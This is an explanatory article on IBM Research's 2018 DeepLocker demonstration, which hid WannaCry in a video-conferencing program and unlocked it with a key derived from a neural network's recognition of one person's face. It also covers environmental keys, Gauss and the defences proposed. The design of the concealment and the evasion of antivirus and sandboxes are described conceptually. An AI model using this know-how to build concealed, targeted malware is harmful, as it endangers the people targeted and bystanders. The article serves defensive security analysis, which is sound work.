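# DeepLocker: IBM Research's 2018 demonstration of malware concealed by a neural network

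## What IBM showed at Black Hat in August 2018

DeepLocker was malware that IBM Research built as a proof of concept to study how attackers might use artificial intelligence (AI) to hide malicious software. IBM researchers Marc Ph. Stoecklin, Dhilung Kirat and Jiyong Jang presented it in August 2018 at Black Hat USA, a computer-security conference in Las Vegas.

For the demonstration, the team hid the ransomware WannaCry inside an ordinary video-conferencing program, according to the blog post that announced the talk (IBM, 2018). WannaCry had locked files on computers around the world in May 2017 and demanded money to release them. The program also contained a neural network that the team had trained to recognise one person's face. While the program ran, it secretly passed snapshots from the computer's camera to the network. It worked normally for everyone else, but when the chosen person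 sat down in front of the camera, their face unlocked WannaCry and the ransomware ran.

Security researchers call the harmful part of such a program, here WannaCry, the payload, and the working program around it the carrier application. The trigger condition is what must be true of a machine or its user before the payload runs, in this case that a particular face is present. The team prepared that trigger from publicly available photographs of a sample target, according to a Reuters story that Carrier Management (2018) reprinted, so an attacker would not have needed to meet the victim first.

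In its post, IBM described a hypothetical case in which millions of people download the program but only one of them is harmed. IBM also wrote in the post that antivirus engines and other analysis tools did not detect the disguised WannaCry, but it did not name any products or give test results.

The talk began at 5 p.m. on Thursday 9 August and was allotted an hour, according to the conference record for the session, Kirat and Jang's *DeepLocker* (2018). SecurityWeek's *IBM Researchers Describe “DeepLocker” as a Stealthy, Evasive, Targeted Attack Methodology* also has Thursday. The Reuters story and eWEEK's *IBM Demonstrates DeepLocker AI Malware at Black Hat*, both previews, put the talk on Wednesday 8 August, when Black Hat (2018) had also scheduled talks. IBM published its own post on the 8th, which probably contributed to the mistake.

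All three presenters worked in a security group that Stoecklin managed at IBM's T.J. Watson Research Center. He told SecurityWeek that the group mainly developed AI to detect threats, and that it studied attackers' methods to anticipate what attackers would do next.

### Thirty years of hiding malware

To explain what DeepLocker added, IBM presented it as the latest step in a short history of malware concealment. Early antivirus programs compared each file with a list of signatures, which are patterns of bytes found in known malware. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, virus writers responded with polymorphic and metamorphic viruses, which change their own code as they spread, so that a pattern from one copy does not match the next. Antivirus companies then developed ways to infer what a file would do by analysing its code without running it.

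During the 1990s malware writers began to encrypt their payloads, scrambling them so that only someone with the right key, a secret string of digits, could restore them. An analyst cannot read the scrambled code, but a computer cannot run it either, so the program eventually has to decrypt the payload into memory, where analysts can see it. Defenders took advantage of this with the sandbox, an isolated computer on which they run a suspicious program and watch what it does.

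Next, in the 2000s, malware began to detect sandboxes. Most sandboxes were virtual machines, simulated computers running inside real ones, and they left traces. Malware that found these traces, or found analysis software running, stopped and left its payload encrypted. IBM cited a May 2018 study in which 98 percent of malware samples used evasive techniques "to varying extents". Because that figure covers any degree of evasion, it shows that evasion was common but gives little indication of how well it worked.

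Defenders then built sandboxes from real hardware, which had no simulation for malware to detect. Some attackers responded with targeted malware that infected machines in stages. The first stage only checked details of the machine, such as usernames and security software. The harmful part arrived later, if the machine passed.

Stuxnet is the best-known example of targeting. American and Israeli intelligence agencies deployed this worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another, against a uranium enrichment plant in Iran, as the Reuters story in Carrier Management recalled. Its payload was meant only for one manufacturer's industrial control systems, in certain configurations of hardware and software. The code contained this trigger condition as a series of explicit checks. Once the worm had escaped from its target and analysts had copies, they could take it apart and work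 out what it was for.

SecurityWeek argued that if Stuxnet's payload had been inside DeepLocker, it would almost certainly never have escaped and its secrets would never have been discovered. IBM's claims support only the second point, because a worm with a concealed payload can still copy itself if the copying code is outside the concealed part. Copies would still have turned up all over the world, and analysts would have had a suspicious program with no way to tell what it was meant to attack.

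IBM told a neat history that led up to its own invention. The older methods did not disappear as newer ones arrived, and IBM described sandbox checks as still prevalent in 2018. But the earlier methods did share a weakness. However well the attacker hid the payload, the trigger condition was a written rule of the form "if this, then that", which a skilled analyst could find in the code, in a configuration file or in the program's network traffic.

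DeepLocker replaced the rule with a deep neural network, a program that learns from examples and stores what it has learned as many numerical weights, which people find hard to interpret. The developers train the network on pictures until it responds correctly to the chosen face, so an analyst who opens the file finds weights rather than a description of the face. In IBM's design, the network also supplied the key to the payload, so the program did not have to carry the key itself. This idea predates DeepLocker.

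### Attacks with AI before DeepLocker

Other researchers had already tried using machine learning, techniques by which programs improve from examples, for attacks. The slides for the Black Hat talk listed several demonstrations from 2015 to 2017. The earliest, *Fuzzing E-mail Filters with Generative Grammars and N-Gram Analysis* (Palka and McCoy, 2015), described a system that composed sensible-looking emails, adapted them to an existing filter and identified content that the filter failed to catch.

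In 2016 DARPA, a research agency of the US Defense Department, held the Cyber Grand Challenge, in which teams of researchers wrote programs that had to attack other systems and defend themselves without human control. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* that the winning program did poorly when it later faced human experts, but they agreed with the organisers that such programs would improve rapidly.

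Four more items on IBM's list date from one week in July 2017. *Wire Me Through Machine Learning* (Singh, 2017), presented at Black Hat, dealt with a fraud in which criminals pose as a chief executive and ask the finance department to transfer money. This fraud had cost more than 400 organisations over 3 billion dollars. Singh and a colleague at the security company Symantec showed how a fraudster could train a model on executives' social-media accounts, travel plans and leaked data, and use the results to plan the approach. The resulting emails resembled genuine ones closely enough to pass a spam filter.

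The next day, two presentations showed attacks on malware detectors. *Bot vs. Bot for Evading Machine Learning Malware Detection* (Black Hat, 2017) used an AI agent to probe a machine-learning detector repeatedly for blind spots. *AVPASS* (Black Hat, 2017) presented a tool for Android phones that inferred an antivirus program's rules and then altered malicious apps to look harmless under them. At DEF CON, another hacker conference in Las Vegas, Petro and Morris (2017), in *Weaponizing Machine Learning*, introduced DeepHack, a neural network that learned by trial and error to break into web applications with no prior knowledge of them. Their announcement was largely a joke about mad scientists, but in it they also predicted that within a year their listeners would be writing such tools or trying desperately to stop them.

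IBM's researchers distinguished these earlier demonstrations from their own work. In what they called an AI-aided attack, the attacker prepares or runs the attack with AI tools that stay on the attacker's side. In an AI-embedded attack, the malware itself contains an AI model. The earlier demonstrations were all AI-aided. The victim encounters an email, a malicious app or a familiar kind of break-in, and the defender never sees the model behind it.

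DeepLocker carries its model to the victim's machine and can recognise its target there. Stoecklin told eWEEK that the program was entirely self-contained, which meant it did not need the calls to an attacker's server that often let defenders catch malware. But any defender who obtains the program can also study the model, so the attacker has to rely on neural networks being far harder to read than ordinary code.

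### The forecast of February 2018

DeepLocker appeared six months after Brundage and colleagues had published the most extensive public forecast of attacks of this general kind. The 26 authors came from universities, think tanks, companies and a civil-liberties group, and their work began with a workshop in Oxford in February 2017. They considered only technology that already existed, at least in the laboratory, or was plausible within five years.

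Brundage and colleagues based much of their forecast for cyberattacks on a trade-off between reach and quality. A fraudster can send one crude message to a million people, or can research a single victim and write something convincing, which is known as spear phishing. Spear phishing works better but takes skilled labour. If AI did the research and the writing, attackers could send convincing messages to many people. Brundage and colleagues therefore expected more people to be capable of attacks and to carry them out more often, including against victims who had not been worth the effort before. They also expected attacks to be more finely targeted and harder to trace.

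DeepLocker is finely targeted, as spear phishing is, but it uses a different method. A spear phisher sends a message to a chosen victim, while IBM's hypothetical attacker sends the program to everyone and relies on it to identify the victim.

Two passages in the forecast come closer to IBM's design. The first is the point that AI could direct malware where no human can. Stuxnet's makers, for example, could not send it instructions once it had arrived, because it was built for computers with no outside connection. The second is a fictional scenario in which a cleaning robot slips into a government ministry in Berlin, joins the ministry's own robots and spends the morning collecting litter and sweeping corridors. When its camera detects the finance minister, it stops cleaning, heads towards her and explodes. This scenario already has the harmless carrier, the hidden payload and the face as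 trigger, but it is one of the forecast's physical attacks, and none of the digital scenarios has the same structure.

Neither group could cite a real case. Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI; every disclosed offensive use was an experiment by researchers. They quoted a survey of Black Hat attendees in which 62 percent of respondents expected AI to be used in attacks within twelve months, which is evidence of what the profession expected rather than of what attackers were doing.

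In August Stoecklin told eWEEK that IBM had seen no attackers using anything like DeepLocker. He told Reuters that it might already have happened and might come to light only in two or three years, and the story in Carrier Management added that such programs might be too good to catch. But there would also be no known cases if nobody had built such a program. Brundage and colleagues had already made the point more carefully, writing that a successful attack often leaves no sign of whether AI, a person or simple automation carried it out.

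*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* gave advice on research that bears directly on what IBM did. It described AI as a dual-use technology, meaning that the same knowledge serves harmful and beneficial ends. It argued that researchers should let the possibility of misuse influence what they work on, and should approach the people concerned when they can foresee a harmful application. It also raised, as a question for study, whether some results need a risk assessment before publication. One example was offensive security research that uses AI, which trusted organisations might share among themselves but which could do harm if it spread more widely. The report stressed that openness has clear benefits and that restricting code would never stop a determined attacker.

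IBM chose to present DeepLocker publicly. Security researchers who find a dangerous flaw customarily tell the product's maker and give it time for a repair before publishing. That custom was of little help here because DeepLocker did not depend on a flaw in any one product, so there was no single company to warn. IBM defended publication by comparing it to making a vaccine, which requires examining the virus, and said that the talk would cover countermeasures as well as the attack.

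IBM also argued that the AI tools and the malware techniques were already public, so somebody would combine them before long. If that is right, keeping DeepLocker secret would have given only a little protection. An attacker starting from the public parts would still have had to write custom code and train a model, as Kirat told eWEEK IBM had done.

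## IBM's case that DeepLocker was a new kind of threat

Stoecklin told Forbes that DeepLocker "fundamentally differs from any malware that exists today", according to Biometric Update's *IBM researchers develop biometric malware to prepare for AI vs. AI future*. According to the abstract of Kirat and Jang's talk, DeepLocker combined AI and malware techniques that were already in use. IBM claimed only that the way it combined them was new, with one neural network both recognising the victim and supplying the key to the payload.

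### From a face to a key

A computer stores a snapshot from the camera as a grid of numbers for the brightness and colour of each point. IBM used a deep convolutional network, a common type of neural network for images, which passes this grid through many layers of arithmetic. The early layers respond to simple features such as edges, and the later ones to larger patterns. The network then outputs a much shorter list of numbers, called a template, that describes the face. During training, developers adjust the network's weights until photographs of one person give similar templates and photographs of different people give dissimilar ones.

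An ordinary face-recognition system, such as the one that unlocks a phone, stores a template of the owner's face and compares each new face with it. The phone unlocks if the two are similar enough. Developers set the required similarity according to how often they will tolerate a stranger getting in. *Deep CNN Face Matchers Inherently Support Revocable Biometric Templates*, a 2025 paper, used a rate of one false match in 10,000.

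Malware that recognized its victim the way a phone recognizes its owner would have two weaknesses. It would have to carry a template of the victim, and its check would end in a yes or a no, so an analyst could alter the program to treat every answer as a yes and run the payload in the laboratory.

DeepLocker converts the neural network's output into a fixed string of digits and uses that string as the key, so there is no yes-or-no result to alter. Stoecklin told SecurityWeek that the program can derive the key that unlocks the payload only when the camera sees the right person. Any other face produces a different string, and a wrong key turns the encrypted payload into meaningless data. In an independent account of the design, *The First Step Towards Modeling Unbreakable Malware*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2020) stressed that the key is nowhere in the program, so the payload would stay encrypted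 even if the attacker published all the code.

Security researchers call this kind of key, computed from features of the surroundings, an environmental key. Many environmental keys can be computed without a neural network. A computer's name, for example, is the same series of characters every time, so a program can put it through a hash function, which turns any input into a short string of fixed length. Cryptographers design hash functions so that even the slightest change to the input gives an unrelated result.

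That property makes an ordinary hash useless for faces, because even two snapshots taken a second apart would produce unrelated hashes. *Finding yourself is the key*, a presentation on deriving keys from faces, calls this the "fuzziness problem". Light, pose and expression change, so two images of one face are rarely identical, yet they must produce the same key. A trained network first removes most of this variation. Two photographs of the victim may differ at thousands of points and still give nearly the same template, so the last step only has to correct for the small differences that remain.

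Deriving a strong key from a person's body is still hard. In *Fuzzy Extractors are Practical*, Chase and Shukla wrote that decades of work had left a chasm between theory and practice, and they presented an iris system that they said closed it. Their keys had 105 bits of entropy, so someone guessing a key would face about 2<sup>105</sup> equally likely possibilities. The system accepted the right person 92 percent of the time. An attacker can tolerate the failures more easily than the owner of a login system can, because the victim will probably make another video call.

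DeepLocker's encrypted payload sits in the carrier application but outside the neural network, which contributes only the key. A defender who examined the network alone would find no malware in it. IBM's abstract has caused some confusion on this point because it says that DeepLocker uses a network "to hide its attack payload in benign carrier applications", which is easy to misread as placing the payload inside the network. *EvilModel* (2021) and *MalModel* (2024) deal with the technique that people mistake for DeepLocker, in which the attacker stores the payload among a network's weights. Both papers correctly describe DeepLocker as malware that uses a model's output as a key.

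The network's presence would not necessarily raise suspicion either. Kirat told eWEEK that many ordinary applications already contain machine-learning models, so a company would expect to see such code.

### Three things to conceal

IBM argued that an analyst who had only the model would struggle to work out what kind of target the malware was meant to attack, which particular target it was, and what the payload would do.

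The argument rests on the difficulty of interpreting a neural network's weights. No single weight represents a name or even the shape of a nose, because recognition comes from millions of weights acting together. Stoecklin said that even AI researchers do not fully understand how this works, according to Bizety's *IBM Research Develops DeepLocker, an AI Powered Malware Proof of Concept*. The antivirus company G DATA disputed that DeepLocker was a threat yet, but agreed in its blog post of 14 August 2018 that such methods prevent analysts from seeing a program's logic by reading its code. *AI-Powered GUI Attack and Its Defensive Methods* (2020) also said that analysts who found the malware would find it very hard to work out whom or what it was targeting. These are judgements about neural networks in general, and none of the sources reports an attempt to analyse DeepLocker.

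The kind of target is probably the easiest of the three to discover. In principle it could be a face, a voice, a place or some feature of the machine, and IBM suggested to SecurityWeek that a network could even recognise a journalist by the writing style of the documents on the computer. But an analyst would normally have the whole carrier application, not just the model. Someone who saw the program passing camera snapshots to a neural network could reasonably guess that it was looking for something visible, most likely a person, although a video-conferencing program has an innocent reason to use the camera.

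Finding the particular target is harder. The templates alone don't identify it, because they have no meaning outside the network that produced them. *Deep CNN Face Matchers Inherently Support Revocable Biometric Templates* showed that separately trained networks can recognise faces equally well and still produce strongly incompatible templates. The analyst would have to run one face after another through DeepLocker's own network to see whether the payload decrypted.

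IBM considered it "virtually impossible" to go through every possible trigger condition this way. Ji and colleagues went further and argued that the search would be at least as hard as breaking AES-128, a standard encryption method with 2<sup>128</sup> possible keys, too many for any existing computer to try. Their argument holds only if the defender doesn't know what kind of target to look for. If the defender knows that it is a face, there are only about eight billion living candidates, or roughly 2<sup>33</sup>. Nobody has photographs of all of them, but IBM trained its network on public photographs of the target, which a defender could also find. A defender with a good list of likely targets might therefore succeed by trial and error. The search would take much longer if the trigger condition combined several features, and IBM told SecurityWeek that a few details, such as location and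 internet address, were enough to single out anyone in the world.

DeepLocker protects the payload's purpose most strongly, and it does so with ordinary encryption. Guessing a 128-bit key directly is hopeless, as Ji and colleagues say, and a better understanding of neural networks would not change that. But an analyst who identifies the target does not need to guess the key if the right photograph of that person will produce it.

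SecurityWeek argued that this concealment would make it almost impossible for investigators to say who was behind an attack, so governments could use such malware with less fear of being blamed. Attackers could also risk using their most valuable exploits, which rely on flaws unknown to the software's maker, because defenders would be less likely to recover and study them. If the payload erased the victim's computer, it could also destroy evidence of the attack. These claims assume that a determined analyst could not defeat the concealment, which IBM's published evidence does not establish.

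### The evidence

IBM's evidence was mainly a live demonstration in which the target's face unlocked WannaCry. It showed that the parts could work together, at least for one person under conditions the presenters controlled.

IBM's second piece of evidence was that antivirus engines and sandboxes did not detect the disguised program, even though by 2018 any antivirus product would have recognised an undisguised copy of WannaCry. But this result follows almost directly from the design, because the encrypted payload matches no known signature and does not run in a sandbox unless the right face is in front of the camera. IBM's claim therefore applies to the period before the trigger. IBM did not say in its post or the abstract whether security software would have stopped WannaCry once it started to encrypt files.

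The team also presented an analysis based on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a public collection that researchers use to test face recognition. It contains 13,233 photographs of 5,749 people, according to a lecture by Patel (2026). IBM's post and abstract include no results from this analysis, such as how often the network failed to recognise the target or mistook someone else for the target. The chapter list for the recording of Kirat and Jang's talk includes key generation, analysis, and closing audience questions about computational cost and face detection, but it has no figures.

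IBM's claim that the payload opens "if—and only if" the program reaches its target depends on how often the network mistakes someone else for the target. Face matchers are usually tested at a rate of one false match in 10,000. At that rate, a program with a million users would attack about a hundred strangers. Analysts could also open the payload easily in the laboratory, because 10,000 photographs of random people would on average include one that worked. IBM's scenario of millions of downloads and a single victim needs a false-match rate several hundred times lower.

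Labeled Faces in the Wild is too small to show that a network is that exact. Even if DeepLocker had rejected all of the other 5,748 people in the collection, that would only give 95 percent confidence that the true rate of false matches was below about one in 1,900, which still allows some 500 mistaken attacks among a million users. Additional conditions such as location would reduce that number, but IBM did not publish a test of those either.

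Outsiders could not run the missing tests themselves and had to rely on IBM's account of how well DeepLocker worked, because IBM does not appear to have released any code. Its page for the talk offers a video. The security company Binary Defense wrote that the researchers had "released a PoC" (proof of concept), but it went on to describe the demonstration. Withholding the code fits the caution about dual-use research that Brundage and colleagues had urged six months earlier.

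### Why IBM expected attackers to follow

IBM based its warning on the public availability of the tools needed to build malware like DeepLocker, not on DeepLocker's exact performance. Stoecklin told SecurityWeek that attackers could "very easily and very quickly" turn open-source AI tools into weapons, and that his team had built DeepLocker's AI entirely from such tools. In *New genre of artificial intelligence programs take computer hacking to another level*, a Reuters story reprinted by Carrier Management, Menn (2018) noted that Google was among the companies giving such tools away.

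Training photographs were just as easy to find. Biometric Update pointed to the many pictures on social media and to a tool that the security company Trustwave had published for professionals who test defences. The tool matched people's LinkedIn photographs with their profiles on other sites.

IBM therefore concluded that governments would no longer be the only ones capable of targeting as precise as Stuxnet's. It wrote that DeepLocker's approach was "feasible in the civilian and commercial realms", and Menn reported that the approach made similar precision possible for people with far fewer resources.

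The comparison covers only part of what made Stuxnet difficult. Its makers also had to get it into a closed plant and write a payload that could damage the machinery there, and a face-recognition network would not help with either. IBM's argument is more convincing for attacks on a person, where the payload can be ordinary malware and the hard part is reaching the right computer.

IBM suggested that an attacker could spread DeepLocker by tampering with a popular program before users downloaded it. It gave SecurityWeek the example of CCleaner, a computer cleanup tool that attackers had infected and millions of people had then downloaded. IBM said that with DeepLocker's concealment, the same infection would have affected only the intended targets. The attacker would still have to break into a software company, which is hard to do, and DeepLocker did nothing to make that easier.

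IBM's comparison with a vaccine was also an argument about timing, because defenders usually study an attack only after it has harmed someone. Stoecklin told eWEEK that many traditional defences would fail to detect the new threats and that researchers needed to develop other methods. If malware of this kind really is so hard to notice, it is reasonable to build a specimen in a laboratory rather than wait to find one. IBM had done a similar exercise earlier that year, in April, when it gave a presentation at the RSA security conference on ways attackers could manipulate machine-learning models.

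Others in the field agreed that attacks were heading this way. Jon DiMaggio, a senior threat analyst at Symantec, told Menn, "I absolutely do believe we're going there." He expected AI to make malware much harder to detect. Menn also quoted Kevin Hodges, a defence researcher who thought that whoever his listeners considered evil was already working on such things. Hodges had recently shown an "entry-level" program, made with open-source training tools, that tried one method of attack after another. His program supports the point about free tools, but it was closer to what IBM called an AI-aided attack than to malware with a model inside it.

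IBM wrote in its post that threats like DeepLocker were coming "very soon". Stoecklin told Menn, "we will see it two or three years from now." If he was right, security researchers should have found a real case by 2020 or 2021.

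## The case that the technique was old and the threat overstated

Twenty years before IBM's post called DeepLocker "an entirely new class of malware", two cryptographers had described malware that takes its decryption key from its surroundings. By 2012, someone had used the idea in a real attack.

### Environmental keys before DeepLocker

Riordan and Schneier's *Environmental Key Generation towards Clueless Agents* (1998) proposed environmental keys to protect programs sent to do a job on someone else's computer. The computer's operator can read everything such a program carries. In the paper's main example, Alice has thought of a smoke detector with a snooze button and wants to know whether somebody has already patented it. She could send a search program to an online patent database, but the database's owner could read the program and steal her idea.

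Alice therefore hashes the phrase "smoke detector with snooze alarm" in two different ways. She puts one result in the program. She uses the other as a key to encrypt the instruction to report back to her, and leaves that key out of the program. At the database, the program hashes every run of five words and compares the result with the one it carries. If they match, it has found the phrase and can compute the key from it. The database's owner sees only meaningless digits, unless the database already contains a description of the idea.

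Riordan and Schneier pointed out that the same construction had a malicious use, which they called a "directed virus". It would carry instructions that only the name of one computer inside one company's network could unlock. Someone who caught a copy elsewhere could take it apart completely without learning what the instructions were. DeepLocker follows the same plan but uses a face instead of a computer's name. Riordan had joined IBM's research laboratory in Zurich by the time their paper appeared, but IBM's 2018 post mentions neither the paper nor environmental keys.

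Work on the idea continued in between. *Use of Cryptography in Malware Obfuscation* (2022) credits Riordan and Schneier with proposing it first and lists later work, including a formal theory of "secure triggers" and studies by professionals who test defences.

The best-known real case is Gauss, a spying program that the Russian security company Kaspersky discovered in the Middle East in 2012. Kaspersky's analysts could read most of it, and it seemed designed mainly to steal banking data. But one part, which spread on USB sticks through the same Windows flaw that Stuxnet had used, contained an encrypted payload that they could not open. Kaspersky explained in *The Mystery of the Encrypted Gauss Payload* that Gauss computed the key from the names of folders on the infected computer, so only a machine with one particular pair of names would unlock the payload.

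Kaspersky tried millions of combinations without success. Its analysts could tell that one of the names began with an unusual character, such as a tilde, or was in a script such as Arabic or Hebrew. They could also tell that the payload was big enough to hold a Stuxnet-like attack on industrial machinery. The company then published samples of the encrypted data and asked the public for help.

In *On Gauss* (2012), the cryptographer Matthew Green presumed that the designers had learned from Stuxnet, whose unprotected code had let researchers identify its target quickly. He expected someone to decrypt the payload by guessing the names, either by luck or by trying enormous numbers of them on graphics processors, rather than by breaking the encryption itself. Gauss repeated its hash 10,000 times for every guess to slow such a search, but Green thought this was too few. Kaspersky's *Hashcat's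 GPU-accelerated Gauss encryption cracker* (2012) reported that Jens Steube, who wrote a well-known password-recovery program, released a free tool for the search at the end of the year.

It does not seem to have worked. Ten years later, *Use of Cryptography in Malware Obfuscation* reported no known decryption of the payload, and no solution appears to have become public by December 2026.

Gauss fits poorly with IBM's history of malware, in which skilled analysts could still expose the triggers of all earlier targeted malware. Kaspersky examined Gauss's code and published a step-by-step account of how the trigger worked, but still could not tell which computer the attackers wanted. Gauss also reached analysts despite its locked payload, whereas SecurityWeek supposed that DeepLocker would have kept Stuxnet from reaching them.

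### What the neural network added

The environmental keys of 1998 and 2012 needed an exact match. Riordan and Schneier had allowed a little flexibility with a key that needed only some of a list of features, but each of those features still had to match exactly, which ruled out using faces as keys.

DeepLocker's tolerance of variation between pictures was therefore a real addition. It extended the possible triggers from data that a computer stores exactly to things it can detect only through a camera or microphone, which let an attacker target a person instead of a machine.

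IBM put more emphasis on another advantage, that analysts cannot read the target out of a neural network. The gain over Gauss is doubtful, because a hash already hides the particular target, and cryptographers design hash functions to prevent anyone from working back from the result to the input. Neural networks are hard to read only as a side effect of how they learn, and researchers may get better at reading them. The network may hide the kind of target a little better. Kaspersky could see that Gauss was looking for folder names, whereas a network that receives camera pictures might be looking for a face, a uniform or a room.

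Many attackers don't need a neural network, because they can hide a payload using a detail they already know about the victim's computer. MITRE ATT&CK's *Execution Guardrails*, an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' methods, lists ten groups and malicious programs under environmental keying. The details it describes include a computer's name, a user account and a disk's serial number, and none of the ten descriptions mentions a neural network. A network is worth training mainly when the attacker knows who the victim is but not which machine they use.

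### "If—and only if" the target appears

The "if—and only if" in the abstract of Kirat and Jang's talk would be almost literally true of a key computed from a computer's name, because two different names practically never give the same hash. It is less exact for DeepLocker's face recognition, because a network that can match different photographs of one person will sometimes also match a photograph of someone else.

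For a very popular program, even a much stricter network than usual would not be strict enough. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that 10 million people use the carrier application and that the network mistakes a stranger for the target once in 100,000 cases, which is ten times stricter than the usual test setting for face matchers. The number of wrong activations to expect is then

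10,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 100.

For an even chance of no wrong activation at all, the attacker would need a false-match rate of about one in 14 million.

The true number would probably be higher than 100, because the calculation gives each user only one chance to be mistaken for the target. In practice, the camera would capture the same person in many calls and under different lighting, and the user's relatives and colleagues would use the same computer. Any users closely related to the target would also be more likely than strangers to match.

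The attacker could make the network stricter so that it activated on fewer wrong targets, but it would then miss the right target more often. An anonymous summary of Kirat and Jang's talk, posted on the website DEV Community, describes attackers as accepting missed activations in exchange for stealth. The abstract's "if and only if" therefore describes an aim, since a real attacker would have to trade one condition against the other.

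Each time the malware activates on the wrong target, it could be discovered. If the payload were WannaCry, a hundred unintended victims would see a ransom demand, and investigators would soon look for a program they all had in common. A payload that quietly copied files might escape notice for longer.

Wide distribution may have spoiled at least one earlier attack. In *Automating Cyber Attacks*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Buchanan, Bansemer and colleagues (2020) wrote that the Conficker worm had infected millions of machines by the time researchers discovered it in November 2008, but that its makers never used it for a meaningful operation afterwards, possibly because it had spread too far and attracted too much attention.

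An attacker using DeepLocker also could not stop a mistake, because the program does not wait for orders. Buchanan and colleagues described the same trade-off in the Morris Worm, which disabled more than 2,000 computers in 15 hours in the 1980s. Its creator gave it no channel for receiving commands, which made it faster and harder to trace, but it did far more damage than he had apparently intended.

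A wrong activation could also expose the payload. Riordan and Schneier acknowledged in 1998 that anyone who has both the program and the surroundings that unlock it can learn all its secrets, though they wrote that this was "often not a problem". It has not been a problem for whoever made Gauss, since nobody with the right computer has come forward. But a stranger whom DeepLocker attacked by mistake would have both a copy of the program and a face that unlocks it. Investigators who suspected the video-conferencing program could ask that person to sit in front of a laboratory camera, perhaps at several angles, until the payload decrypted.

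Investigators could do the same with the intended victim, even if the payload had erased the victim's computer, because identical copies of the program would remain on millions of others and the victim's face would be the same. DeepLocker's concealment is therefore strongest before the first attack, and afterwards it depends on investigators not suspecting the right program.

### Whether defenders could catch it

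Hiding a program's purpose does not hide its odd behaviour. Kaspersky never learned what the locked part of Gauss was for, but it easily recognised Gauss as malware. A defender can delete a suspicious program without knowing whom it was meant to attack.

DeepLocker uses encryption to hide its purpose. It runs inside an application that people expect to use the camera, so there may be little to notice before the trigger. The disguise no longer helps much afterwards, because the WannaCry payload encrypts the user's files one after another, which no video-conferencing program needs to do.

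Monitoring the program's internet traffic would not reveal it before the trigger either. eWEEK reports Stoecklin as saying that DeepLocker "does need to call out to the internet to deliver its malware payload", but the word "not" is almost certainly missing, because the previous paragraph says that monitoring outbound connections "won't work with DeepLocker". According to the abstract of Kirat and Jang's talk, the payload is also already in the carrier application, so there is nothing to download. A payload that stole documents would still have to send them somewhere once it had started.

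IBM's suggested countermeasures mostly concern behaviour. It recommended monitoring how applications behave across many users' devices and raising an alarm when a new application does something unexpected. eWEEK described this as comparing an application with a "known good baseline".

Such a comparison is easiest if an attacker has tampered with a popular program, because defenders then have earlier, clean versions. If the program was malicious from its first release, feeding camera pictures to a neural network is part of its normal behaviour, so comparing it with the baseline would reveal nothing suspicious. The victim's copy would still start to behave differently from millions of others as soon as the payload ran. An alarm at that moment could stop ransomware after it had locked a few files, but it would be less useful against a payload that needed only a second.

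MITRE ATT&CK gives similar advice about environmental keys in general. Under the heading "Do Not Mitigate", it recommends against trying to block the technique itself, because attackers can use so many different features that there is no standard one to guard, and because the keys may protect bystanders by keeping the payload locked on machines that are not targets. The second reason applies only partly to DeepLocker, whose key protects bystanders only as well as the network tells faces apart. MITRE instead advises defenders to stop the attacker's tools earlier or look for the malicious behaviour that follows.

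IBM also proposed deception, or tricks to mislead or disable AI-powered malware. It did not explain in its post how this would work, and eWEEK reported that research on it was still under way. One obvious form would be to show the program photographs of likely targets until it reacts. Riordan and Schneier had also foreseen this approach, which they called "Cartesian deception", and designed their keys to withstand it by making the possibilities too numerous to try.

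The DEV Community summary of Kirat and Jang's talk adds tools for inspecting neural networks, which would show what a model responds to, and tighter control over which programs may use cameras and microphones. Inspection tools would counter the concealment itself, but nobody will inspect a program without first suspecting it. Limiting camera access is much simpler and needs no suspicion, but it fails in the case IBM demonstrated, because people who install a video-conferencing program want it to use their camera.

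### The sceptics

Ilia Kolochenko, the head of the security company High-Tech Bridge, told SecurityWeek that AI would not invent substantially new hacking techniques, that existing technologies could "reliably" deal with the attacks it did produce, and that he saw "absolutely no reason for panic today". SecurityWeek presented him as doubting that DeepLocker would be undetectable, but the remarks it printed are about AI in hacking generally and do not address how DeepLocker works.

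His point about new techniques fits DeepLocker fairly well, since IBM described it as a combination of existing ones. His confidence in existing defences is harder to accept, because environmental keys were an old technique in 2018 and Kaspersky's analysts had still failed to decrypt Gauss's payload. If he meant only that ordinary security software can catch ransomware once it starts to encrypt files, he may have been right, and IBM published no test that would contradict him.

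SecurityWeek printed no reply from IBM. The closest thing to one is Stoecklin's remark, in a separate interview with eWEEK, that many traditional defences would miss the new threats. He and Kolochenko may have disagreed less than it seems, because IBM's evidence concerned the period before the trigger and Kolochenko did not say which stage of an attack he meant.

The Slovak antivirus company ESET was more cautious about either dismissing or affirming the threat. Less than two weeks after the talk, it announced a white paper, *Can artificial intelligence power future malware?* (2018), on how criminals might use AI, including in targeted attacks. Roman Kováč, its chief research officer, said in *Will Machine Learning reshape the threat landscape?* that the company had no evidence of machine learning being used to "power malware", but that this could happen in the very near future. In 2019 ESET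 introduced a second white paper, *Machine-Learning Era in Cybersecurity*, with a stronger warning that attackers recognised the value of machine learning and were misusing it, and that it could power new malware and target specific victims. These statements concern machine learning in general and do not mention DeepLocker.

Buchanan and colleagues make the most developed argument for doubt in their CSET study. They went through the stages of a cyberattack, from choosing a target to doing the damage, and asked at each one whether machine learning would offer anything that ordinary automation did not. They judged it "overhyped and yet still important". Their chapter on how machine learning could change attacks does not mention DeepLocker. The chapter's closest case is Emotet, a network of infected computers whose malware avoids infecting decoy machines. Some analysts speculated that Emotet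 used machine learning to recognise the decoys.

Buchanan and colleagues argued that attackers, especially governments, are generally rational and will adopt machine learning only where it is simpler, cheaper or more effective than their existing tools. Those tools already work well for most attackers. Machine learning also needs relevant data, which attackers often lack, and is complicated to deploy.

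For DeepLocker, the argument about simpler tools is stronger than the argument about data, because photographs of a target are easy to find. An attacker who wants to reach one person can usually send them a convincing email, and Buchanan and colleagues cited a 2019 Verizon study in which 78 percent of attackers conducting cyber-espionage used spear phishing. Breaking into a software company, infecting its product and waiting for one face among millions takes much more work.

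Kevin Henson, who leads malicious code analysis for IBM's X-Force threat intelligence team, raised the objection about novelty against two later demonstrations from outside IBM, BlackMamba and EyeSpy. In an IBM article on AI malware, he said that the concepts behind them were "not new". Defenders had already met malware that hid in memory and changed its own code. Henson was not talking about DeepLocker, which differs from those two because it can make a key from a face. But by the same standard, most of DeepLocker's other parts were not new.

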